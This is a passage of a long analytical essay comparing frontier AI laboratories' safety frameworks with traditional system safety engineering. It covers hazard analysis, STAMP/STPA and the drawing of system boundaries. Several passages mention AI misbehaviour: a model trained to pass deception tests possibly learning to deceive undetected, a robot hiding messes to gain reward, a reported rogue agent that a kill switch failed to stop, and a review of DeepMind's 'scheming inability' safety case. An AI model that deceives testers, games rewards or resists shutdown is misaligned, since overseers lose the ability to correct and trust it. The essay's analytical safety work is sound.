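# Frontier AI safety and system safety engineering: what was reinvented, what was lost, what is new

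## System safety engineering and the charge that AI laboratories reinvented it

System safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in complex systems, and it treats the people and organizations that run a machine as part of the system. Aerospace engineers created the discipline in the 1950s for the first American intercontinental ballistic missiles, as Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor who became its best-known theorist, explained in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Nuclear power, civil aviation and the chemical industry developed their own safety methods in the same decades. In 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, began to publish safety policies. Critics from several fields say that these companies rebuilt methods the older industries already had, hardly consulted those industries, and ended up with weaker versions.

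### Losses, hazards and failures

A car on a highway can illustrate the basic terms of system safety engineering. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible will not accept, such as a death or a wrecked car. Engineers use the word broadly, and NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) includes destroyed property, a lost mission and environmental harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Driving ten meters behind a truck at full speed is a hazard, even though on most days it does not end in a crash. A failure occurs when a part stops doing what its designers specified, such as when a brake line leaks. A safeguard is anything that keeps a hazard from arising or from ending in a loss, such as a second brake circuit or a seat belt.

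Risk combines the probability of a loss with its severity. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor who now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how assessors usually round the probability to the nearest power of ten, sort injuries into a few classes from first aid to death, and place each risk on a grid.

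Failures and hazards can occur separately. A dead car radio is a failure, but it endangers nobody. A driver who tailgates creates a hazard even if the brakes and every other part of the car work perfectly. The ExxonMobil engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tire, which the driver notices at once, from hidden failures, such as a flat spare, which the driver discovers when he needs it.

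### Two ways of explaining an accident

Engineers in the reliability tradition trace accidents to failed components. The discipline grew out of military electronics after the Second World War, and its main tools are better components, safety margins and redundancy, meaning backups that take over when a component fails. In civil aviation, for example, engineers give each component a target failure rate, chosen so that the aircraft as a whole meets the regulator's requirement (Leveson, 2003, *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*).

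Nuclear engineers apply the same reasoning by multiplying probabilities. An accident requires a disturbance, a protection system that fails to respond and physical barriers that fail to contain the result. If, for illustration, a disturbance happens once in 100 years, the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands and the barriers fail once in 100, the probability of an accident in any year is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. This calculation is correct only if the three events are independent. Nuclear engineers justified that assumption by noting that each layer relied on different physics. Leveson points out that software breaks this justification, which slowed the introduction of computers in nuclear plants.

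She considers the approach a success in both industries and credits the slow pace at which their basic designs change, a reason that matters a good deal for AI. Because designs change slowly, investigators can reconstruct an accident, fix its cause and apply the lesson to the next, nearly identical machine, a practice engineers call "fly-fix-fly".

The missile builders could not work that way. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests. In one case, according to an Air Force manual that Leveson quotes, the designers had sized the silo elevator's counterweights for raising a fueled missile to fire it, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower the missile, still fueled, if it was not fired. The drive held the missile until the last five feet of the descent. Investigations found so many such problems that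 the military retired the whole system early. The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon with a formal system safety program in its contract, and in 1969 the Department of Defense issued a standard, MIL-STD-882, requiring such a program for everything it bought.

Engineers in this second tradition look at how the parts interact, and one of Leveson's favorite examples shows why. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had instructions that, if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day, when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated,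 a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

In Leveson's account, every component worked as specified, including the computer, the sensor and the relief valve, so an engineer measuring their reliability would have found nothing wrong. The remedy was to change the design so that the water valve opens before the catalyst valve.

Leveson used cases like this one to build STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general model of accidents that she proposed in a journal article (Leveson, 2004) and developed in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The model starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "no catalyst without enough cooling water". Controllers, which can be computers, plant operators, managers or regulators, enforce these constraints. Each controller acts on the level below it, receives feedback from that level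 and relies on some understanding of its current state. An accident happens when this control is inadequate. Nobody may have stated the constraint, the right command may have come too late, or missing feedback may have left a controller's understanding out of date. A broken part is only one possible cause. At the English plant, nobody had given the computer the constraint, so an investigator using STAMP would go up a level and ask who wrote the instructions, what they knew about the chemistry, and who should have checked. A related procedure, STPA, applies the same reasoning to a design before anything has gone wrong.

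### What the laboratories do

A frontier laboratory trains a general-purpose model, and its staff or outside evaluators then test it for dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice toward a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behavior. The company's published policy, called a frontier safety framework, sets out how it must act on the results, with capability thresholds and the safeguards that must be in place once a model crosses one. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting the model from theft. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the frameworks mention expert workshops,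 internal discussions and forecasting as ways to decide which dangers to test for, but that none describes a systematic method.

### The charge and the people who make it

The strongest form of the charge is that AI laboratories adopted little of what engineers had learned about safety over half a century, through accidents that killed many people. Engineers had learned that safety is a property of whole systems, that parts which each work as intended can together cause a disaster, that hazards should be identified before a system is built, and that schedules and office politics help cause accidents. According to the charge, the laboratories instead treated the model as the thing to fix, tested it and called good results safety. When they did reach sound ideas, they did so late and by trial and error, even though the technology's worst errors may leave no chance to try again.

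Academic safety engineers make the technical part of this case. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), of Delft University of Technology, responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts. He argues that AI safety researchers mistake a model's reliability for safety. Reliability is not sufficient, he says, because an accurate facial recognition system can be used to persecute people. He says it is not necessary either, because weather models in aviation make mistakes, and flights stay safe because crews update the forecast with live measurements and train for sudden changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on safety science to make the same kind of criticism of how AI developers argue that their systems are safe.

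Scholars of AI ethics and philosophy also object to treating AI as unprecedented. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that AI is so alien that traditional safety concepts "must be reinvented from scratch". They classify benchmarks, alignment training and robustness tests as checks on a component, which are useful but cannot establish safety by themselves. One of the four researchers works at Google Research, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier among the technologies that have needed a safety discipline.

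Practitioners tend to compare the laboratories with places where they have worked. The ExxonMobil engineer writes that a mature industry facing a risk of this size would halt operations, and that he knows of no major laboratory that has published even a rough estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. David Robinson worked at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches before resigning in 2026, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay explaining his departure, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear power or aviation. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026),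 he gives the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other checks at the airport catch the mistake, and Robinson says AI does not yet have such checks.

These critics disagree sharply about AI. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" and regard the worry about extinction as a distraction from harms in real systems. The ExxonMobil engineer thinks extinction is extremely likely if anyone builds a superintelligence, and he wants an international agreement against building one. Because they disagree so much, the charge is hard to dismiss as a by-product of one camp's view of the future. For the same reason, "use the older methods" can stand for quite different demands, from better incident reporting to a halt.

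### Three claims in one

The charge contains three claims that each need their own evidence: the ideas were old, the laboratories did not use the sources, and something was lost as a result.

Many of these ideas are undisputedly older than their use in AI. Nuclear licensing relied on multiple independent barriers long before anyone proposed layered safeguards for a language model. The laboratories sometimes acknowledge this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) as already in use in other safety-critical industries.

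It is harder to establish whether the laboratories used these sources. The sources were certainly available, since Dobbe's chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Leveson's lessons to AI before the first frontier safety framework appeared. The frameworks contain no systematic hazard method, which suggests that their drafters did not work from that literature, but a policy document is poor evidence of what its drafters had read. The charge fits the laboratories better than it fits AI safety research as a whole. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, drawn partly from established safety-engineering outlets. Very few dealt with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing a risk. Much engineering-style research therefore existed while the laboratories were writing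 their first policies.

The most important charge is that something was lost, and it has the least direct support. Reinventing a good method does little harm if the new version works. To show a loss, a critic has to name a hazard that a laboratory missed and the older methods would have exposed. Robinson comes close when he connects OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and repairing them afterwards with two events in 2026: an OpenAI model attacked the software company Hugging Face, and a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. His testimony carries weight because of the job he held, but it does not show which analysis would have caught either problem. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

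### The reply that AI is different

The laboratories' main defense is that AI differs too much from reactors and airliners for their safety methods to transfer. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Some critics accept part of this argument. Dobbe agrees that general-purpose AI has an unusually broad range of uses, that its developers do not understand how their models work, and that the systems act with growing autonomy. The ExxonMobil engineer notes that his old profession had decades of accident data and detailed causal models, whereas AI developers have benchmarks. He writes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for smarter-than-human systems.

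He also describes a difficulty that refineries don't have, because a valve can't learn to pass its inspection. Suppose that developers test a model for deception, catch it deceiving, and train it until it passes. They may have taught it to be honest, or they may have taught it to deceive without getting caught, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

The reply is strong if the critics want the laboratories to adopt the reliability tradition. On Leveson's own account, failure rates and fly-fix-fly work because designs barely change, and frontier models change every few months. The reply is much weaker if the critics want the systems tradition, because missile and space engineers adopted it under similar conditions, with unproven technology, very complex designs and little opportunity to test. These engineers relied mostly on qualitative judgments, since the numbers did not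 exist at an early stage. They also did not need to foresee every accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents* points out that engineers can rule out whole classes of accident without listing all the causes, just as a ship carries lifeboats whatever might sink it.

Kasirzadeh answers the reply differently. She points out that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. But the missile engineers gave up on learning this way because they could not accept the failures, so her point is less reassuring than she intends.

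General-purpose models still pose a problem for the systems tradition. An engineer working from the top down starts by specifying what the system is for and what it must never do, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't fully specify either. Leveson warned in 1995, in a passage that Dobbe quotes, that the most serious software problems arise when "nobody understands what the software should do". OpenAI treats this difficulty as a reason to approach the rigor of older industries gradually. Dobbe concludes that people who build safety-critical systems should often leave general-purpose models out of them. Engineers could act on his conclusion today, one hospital or power grid at a time, but it offers little help with a model that the public already uses for many purposes.

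### The safety engineer's tasks, in order

Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety come in the early phases of a project, so the order of the work matters. Textbooks and industries divide it up in different ways, but a safety engineer who starts on a new system does roughly the following:

1. Draw the boundary of the system and decide which losses count.
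2. Find the hazards, and the ways they could arise, while the design can still change.
3. Settle how much risk is acceptable, and who has the authority to accept it.
4. Design out the hazards where possible, put safeguards around the rest, and check that a single cause cannot defeat several safeguards at once.
5. Argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.
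6. Submit the argument, before operation begins, to someone with the power to refuse.
7. Find other kinds of evidence where no affordable amount of testing could settle the matter, as developers of self-driving cars have had to do.
8. Investigate accidents and near misses, including the organization's own part in them, and change the design accordingly.

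## Dating the borrowing: safety engineering ideas in AI safety writing, 2016–2023

Anyone can test part of the charge by reading the references in AI safety papers from before the first frontier safety frameworks, which Anthropic published in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Reference lists are an imperfect guide, since authors cite books they have barely read and leave out ideas they absorbed years ago. Still, the lists changed a good deal between 2016 and 2022. The best-known agenda of 2016 cites nothing on hazard analysis, but in 2022 two researchers concerned with human extinction cited three works by Leveson.

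### Two beginnings in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design of a learning system, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot may cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none, or knock over a vase because that is the quickest route. It may be impractical to check the robot against the true objective often. The robot may also do damage while it is still learning, or in surroundings its training never covered.

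"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) notes that accidents happen in almost any engineering discipline, but none of its 170 references deals with hazard analysis, accident models or safety standards. The closest it comes is a mention of researchers who mathematically verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, and it adds that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

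In one passage, Amodei and colleagues came close to reinventing the concept of a hazard. They did not want the robot to carry a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronics, whether or not it planned to use the water. A safety engineer would call the bucket in that room a hazard and write a constraint against it. Amodei and colleagues wanted something more general, so they considered penalizing the robot for "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. They explained that this would not quite work. A robot that can cut the power to a million houses by pressing a button can only press it or not press it, so the measure counts the button as one bit of influence, the same as a light switch.

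"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) acknowledges that designers can write rules for the dangers they foresee, but argues that increasingly autonomous systems will need more than case-by-case rules. That is fair, and the older disciplines had no machine that recognized new hazards by itself. But hazard analysis is a procedure for foreseeing more of the dangers, and the paper does not discuss it.

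Five months earlier, Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, had started from engineering in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He took his definition of safety from the philosophers of risk Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who define making something safe as reducing both expected harm and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that people could in principle remedy.

Varshney pointed out that machine learning handles only the expected harm. If a model h predicts an outcome y from features x, its risk is R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)], the average of a loss function L over all the cases it might meet. Developers can't compute this average, so they minimize the average loss on their training examples and rely on it approaching R(h) as the number of examples grows. Varshney noted that the training examples may come from a different population than the cases in actual use, and may omit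 rare cases entirely. A hospital that uses the model on only a few patients may also get results far from the long-run average. Finally, the loss function usually measures prediction errors, regardless of how much they harm the people affected.

To close the gaps he used four strategies that Möller and Hansson had found across engineering:

- **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard, as an airship builder does by not using hydrogen. For machine learning, Varshney suggested models that people can interpret, and dropping features with no causal link to the outcome.
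- **Safety reserves** are the extra strength an engineer builds into a beam. Let θ stand for what the developer does not know, such as how future patients will differ from past ones, and let R\*(θ) be the risk of the best possible model if θ were known. The developer then picks the h that keeps the worst shortfall, max over θ of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), as small as possible.
- **Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as a fuse does. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Varshney warned that the usual trigger for this, the model's own confidence, means little where it had no training examples, so people should always check rare cases by hand.
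- **Procedural safeguards** include audits, warnings and open data.

This was real borrowing from a reliability engineering journal, and *Concrete Problems* did not cite it. The borrowing was also selective. Varshney's 20 references include neither Leveson nor any safety standard, and his analysis mostly concerns the predictions of one model and leaves other parts of the system to future work. Later in 2016, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney applied the same four strategies to physical machines run by software and to data products.

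### From crash reports to Leveson

In a 2018 blog post, DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The post opened with a comparison to building a rocket. Specification meant stating what a system is for, robustness meant withstanding disturbances, and assurance meant monitoring and controlling the system while it runs, with tools that let people inspect a model or switch it off. Safety engineers use "assurance" differently, to mean evidence good enough to justify confidence in a system.

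Raji and Dobbe (2024), from the AI Now Institute in New York, challenged the 2016 agenda more directly. Their workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, written in 2020 but not posted until 2024, compared three of the concrete problems with real cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. This resembles what AI safety researchers call "absent supervision", in which a system is left without the human it depends on. But Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that they "rarely did so". In the Tesla crash of 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment, which is the property that researchers on safe interruptibility try to guarantee, but he relied on the automation and did not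 act.

Their third case is weaker because it was more a failed product than an accident. A Houston cancer center spent $62 million over five years on a tool built with IBM's Watson, which had learned from medical guidelines and journals instead of patient records. A drug approved on the results of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, changed how doctors treat that disease, but Watson did not adapt. No physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

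Raji and Dobbe also overstated the Uber finding when they wrote that the NTSB had declared the company's inadequate safety culture the official cause. In his later chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe reported more carefully that the investigators had named the driver's behavior as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe's main point still holds, because a better algorithm for absent supervision would not have made the managers more attentive. Amodei and colleagues could reply that they had listed open research problems and had never claimed to explain every crash.

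The 2020 paper relied on accident investigations and research on human factors, and did not cite Leveson. Dobbe's chapter, which he finished in January 2022, is built on her. It takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and applies each to AI:

1. *High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.* Developers should look for hazards in the whole system. If police already patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there even with a statistically fair prediction model, and their arrest records will then train the next model.
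2. *Accidents involve the whole organization around a machine, and a chain of events describes them badly.* Designers should state constraints and decide who enforces them. After the Tesla crash, for example, the company could make sure that the car detects a crossing truck, or restrict the feature to situations where missing one causes no danger.
3. *Probabilities may not be the best way to express risk.* Training makes a bad output less likely but guarantees nothing. Dobbe proposed checking that whoever controls a process has a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of the process. He found all four missing in the Netherlands, where authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.
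4. *Operator error is a product of the operator's environment.* A good design offers more than one way to intervene, lets people act in small steps, and shows them their mistakes while they can still undo them.
5. *Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.* Most serious software accidents come from flawed requirements. Dobbe called large language models "unsafe by design", because of their complexity and flexibility and because their developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.
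6. *Systems migrate toward higher risk.* Pressure to cut costs wears down safeguards in predictable ways, so organizations need audits, investigations and reporting systems.
7. *Blame is the enemy of safety.* People must be able to report problems without fear. Boeing's two 737 MAX crashes are Dobbe's example of a company that went wrong inside an industry known for its safety culture.

Dobbe thought it was clear that the AI literature and AI policy proposals had yet to absorb these lessons, and naive to expect developers to apply the strategies straightforwardly. His examples are all accidents and scandals that he explained afterwards, when the missing constraint is easy to see. None shows an engineer using STPA to find a hazard that an AI system's developers had overlooked, which is the evidence a laboratory would most want before adopting the method.

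### The researchers worried about extinction

By 2021, the community worried about catastrophic AI was drawing on safety engineering, though papers by Dobbe and Raji, who were outside that community, could suggest it knew nothing of the field. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) began their case by citing a 1984 report on system safety in aircraft acquisition for the point that most critical safety decisions come early in development. They proposed that organizations like those that run nuclear plants and aircraft carriers might operate future AI systems, and they recognized that operators learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. They also drew a Swiss cheese diagram, a standard picture in accident research in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The slices in their version are areas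 of research, such as robustness and alignment, whereas a diagram of a nuclear plant's defenses would show barriers that exist in the plant, and an engineer could check whether one event might breach several of them.

The four authors, who included John Schulman of OpenAI, also gave an early version of the reply that AI is different. They argued that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, so methods for software should not be expected to carry over to machine learning. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, the network doesn't divide into modules, and a short patch can't fix it.

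The history they invoked supports a different conclusion. When methods developed for hardware failed on software, Leveson moved the analysis from the parts to the system. Inscrutable weights are a severe problem for an engineer who wants to inspect components, but matter less for a rule about what a model may be connected to. The authors had a stronger argument when they pointed to capabilities that emerge unexpectedly and to systems that act in open-ended environments, because those make system-level rules hard to write.

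A year later Dan Hendrycks, the first author, drew much more on the older literature in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). He and Mazeika complained that writing on existential risk relied on "inchoate hazard analysis". They cited three works by Leveson, along with the sociologist Charles Perrow on accidents in complex systems, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz on inherent safety, and Todd La Porte on organizations that avoid disasters. They reproduced a version of Leveson's diagram of the control structure around a system, rejected the search for a single root cause, and called safety an emergent property. The paper is evidence against the claim that the extinction-minded wing of AI safety ignored safety engineering.

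Hendrycks and Mazeika took the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability from general risk analysis. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. They also mention an extended version that divides the product by the ability to cope, which may be zero once people lose control of a strong AI and would make the risk unlimited. They measured reliability in "nines", where a probability p of success has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. In a simple model where catastrophe occurs at a constant average rate, each additional nine makes it ten times less likely and lets civilization last ten times longer on average.

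The two traditions are hard to reconcile here. Leveson's first lesson is that reliable parts do not make a safe system, so the nines help only if "success" means that no catastrophe happens anywhere in the system, and nobody has the data to estimate how likely that is. Hendrycks and Mazeika also defined a hazard as a source of danger, whereas Leveson defines it as a state of the system that designers can forbid. Their eight "speculative hazards and failure modes", among them deception, power-seeking and weaponization, were by their own account already commonplace in discussions of existential risk. So they borrowed the principles of hazard analysis but not a procedure for finding hazards. Their new tool, the X-Risk Sheet, helps researchers assess what their own papers contribute to safety, whereas an STPA study would analyze a particular system.

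Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later expanded this material into the safety engineering chapter of the center's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The chapter covers the risk formula, the nines of reliability and safe design, then compares models that trace accidents to failed components with systemic models, including STAMP. The textbook came out in 2024, too late to influence the first frameworks.

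### Advice addressed to the companies

Practitioners were also hearing about the older methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, then asked for their first reactions to two engineering methods, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail and what would follow. The researchers concluded that both methods could give structure to disjointed and inconsistent work, but that the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt. First reactions can show whether people find a method plausible but not whether it catches more problems, and the researchers called for work to test that.

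OpenAI had some of this expertise in-house. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, co-wrote OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model Codex. In 2022 she and several OpenAI colleagues published a hazard analysis framework for such models, and in 2023 she published a critique of how AI developers assess risk.

The most pointed advice came in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, reviewed ten techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. These included STPA, risk matrices and bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram with a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. Koessler and Schuett conceded that the techniques would "certainly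 not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, but thought companies should at least take the straightforward step of looking at what other industries do.

### What the first frameworks acknowledged

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 acknowledged one borrowing from another field. Its AI Safety Levels loosely follow the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which prescribe stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. The analogy is weak in one respect, because microbiologists usually know which organism they are handling before they choose the level, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to discover what it can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models from low to critical in categories such as cybersecurity. Neither company attached a bibliography, so counting citations reveals almost nothing about what the drafters borrowed,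 and they may have known far more than they acknowledged.

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who are listed first on *Concrete Problems*, later co-founded Anthropic. Schulman, who co-wrote both the 2016 and the 2021 agendas, co-founded OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, founded the research center whose evaluation team, now called METR, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. So people who had written the agenda without hazard analysis were leading or advising the organizations that produced the first frameworks. This doesn't prove that the agenda shaped the policies, but it makes their resemblance unsurprising, since both look for danger mainly in the model.

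The record therefore supports a narrower charge than the critics usually make. AI safety researchers as a group did refer to safety engineering. Varshney did so from the start, and by 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika were drawing on the same author as Dobbe, though they take the opposite side in the debate about extinction. In 2025 Dobbe found it encouraging that the International AI Safety Report mentions system safety approaches. These researchers borrowed mostly vocabulary and design principles. They borrowed the procedures engineers use in daily work much less often, and usually only as proposals.

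The charge of neglecting safety engineering is strongest against the companies' first policies, which named hardly any engineering sources and described no systematic hazard method. Dobbe's lessons, the Codex hazard analysis and a review written specifically for such companies had already been published. The older methods were therefore not hard to find, though the companies can argue that they would not have worked on their models.

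## Drawing the boundary of the system

A safety engineer starts by writing down what the system is, who will use it and where, and which losses count. The later work depends on this description, because an engineer who leaves out the maintenance crew will not look for the hazards the crew creates or faces. This step is also the basis for AI companies' best argument that the older methods don't fit, since a general-purpose model has no particular user or workplace.

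### Why a part has no safety of its own

Safety engineers will not call a part safe or unsafe until they know where it will be used. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, so nobody can assess safety without knowing the surroundings.

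*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it has close contact with frail people who may move unpredictably, so its engineers limit the force it can apply and take great care over its control software. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, so the most important safeguard may be a switch that lets them disable the robot's autonomy before they start work and restore it from a safe distance. A safety assessment for one setting would be of little use in the other.

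Aviation shows how much depends on these early decisions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the failures behind modern aircraft accidents occurred when engineers wrote safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and never because they failed to check that the finished system met its requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a false reading from a single sensor.

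### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper for a conference on frontier safety frameworks that the UK AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley in November 2024. They organized it around four questions:

1. *What is the system?* The answer includes the machine, its surroundings, and the people who run it and use it.
2. *How good does it have to be?* Somebody has to decide how often each kind of harm may happen. For the worst failures in civil aviation, the standard is that engineers do not expect one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of a type.
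3. *How does criticality affect development?* Criticality means how much harm a failure could do. Developers can't make everyday software fit for flight control by trying harder, because critical systems need different methods.
4. *How much should we trust it?* An assessor may conclude that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours and be only 95 percent confident of it, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

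The answer to the first question, what the system is, affects the answers to the other three. If the system is a language model, "how good" tends to mean its score on a test. If the system is a hospital ward where doctors use a language model, "how good" means how many patients come to harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that AI developers draw the boundary too narrowly. They wrote that engineers of complex systems have often made the mistake of considering only the equipment, and that the equivalent mistake in AI is to consider only the algorithm. A wider boundary would include members of the public, who have no training and find uses the designers never imagined, and the machinery that delivers the service. Their example of a failure in that machinery is the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world. In the corporate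 and national frameworks they examined, the main remedy for a dangerous model was to adjust the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

That was in 2024, and the companies have revised their frameworks since. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) found the same fault in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The six outside reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. DeepMind had limited the argument to "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. The phrase could mean use by a few researchers or by most of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

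DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may well have better answers on file. They also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it purely as research. A vague boundary matters little in a research paper, but a company that relied on one to release a model would not know what it had shown to be safe.

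### Khlaaf's operational envelope

In March 2023, Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had worked on the hazard analysis for OpenAI's Codex, made a related argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf objected that many AI developers use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals and values that people intend. Engineers would call that a requirement, because it describes what the system should do. Safety concerns the harm that can follow even when the system meets its requirements. A tutoring program could be accurate, patient and encouraging, as its designers intended, and still keep a twelve-year-old up until three in the morning.

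In Khlaaf's view, developers who confuse alignment with safety can neglect safety while believing they are working on it. She also argued that alignment should not count even as part of safety, which seems too strong. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, an engineer has to treat that as a source of harm. A model might also deceive its testers, which makes alignment harder to set aside.

Khlaaf also complained that writers on AI use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably and confuse both with "threat", a security term for something that acts on the system from outside. A company that lists "cybersecurity" among its risks has named only a topic, and still has to work out what could happen, how often and how badly. AI developers also use "red teaming" differently from computer security specialists, for whom it means a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond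 to a real one. The developers' version looks for harmful outputs, and Khlaaf would call it boundary testing or stress testing. She worried that the borrowed terms make the work seem more rigorous than it is.

As a remedy, Khlaaf proposed an operational envelope, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. She adapted it from the operational design domain that developers write for automated cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets, and Khlaaf thought the same reasoning should apply to a language model. She argued that the lack of such an envelope had made the risk of general models "intractable" to evaluate, because they have too many applications. Aviation regulators certify particular designs and have no procedure for a generic vehicle.

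Her envelope has five categories:

- the application, such as health or education
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system holds
- the routes by which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics such as race and disability
- the assets at stake

Assessors take one application at a time and go through every category, including those that don't look dangerous. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program that detects skin cancer was trained on images of too few non-white patients, so it may miss cancer in those patients. She rated this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency.

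The frequency rating is the weak point. Khlaaf left probability estimation outside the scope of her paper because nobody had a sound method for it. She also acknowledged that the Codex framework did not make clear how to assess a model across many applications. The security firm Trail of Bits published her paper while launching an AI assurance service. It therefore had a commercial interest in the claim it made in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) that "we don't need to reinvent the wheel".

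### One model in a school and a hospital

Suppose that two customers buy the same language model. A school company turns it into a homework helper for pupils aged 11 to 16. A hospital turns it into an agent that reads patients' records, drafts notes and prepares drug orders. The descriptions might begin like this:

| | Homework helper | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
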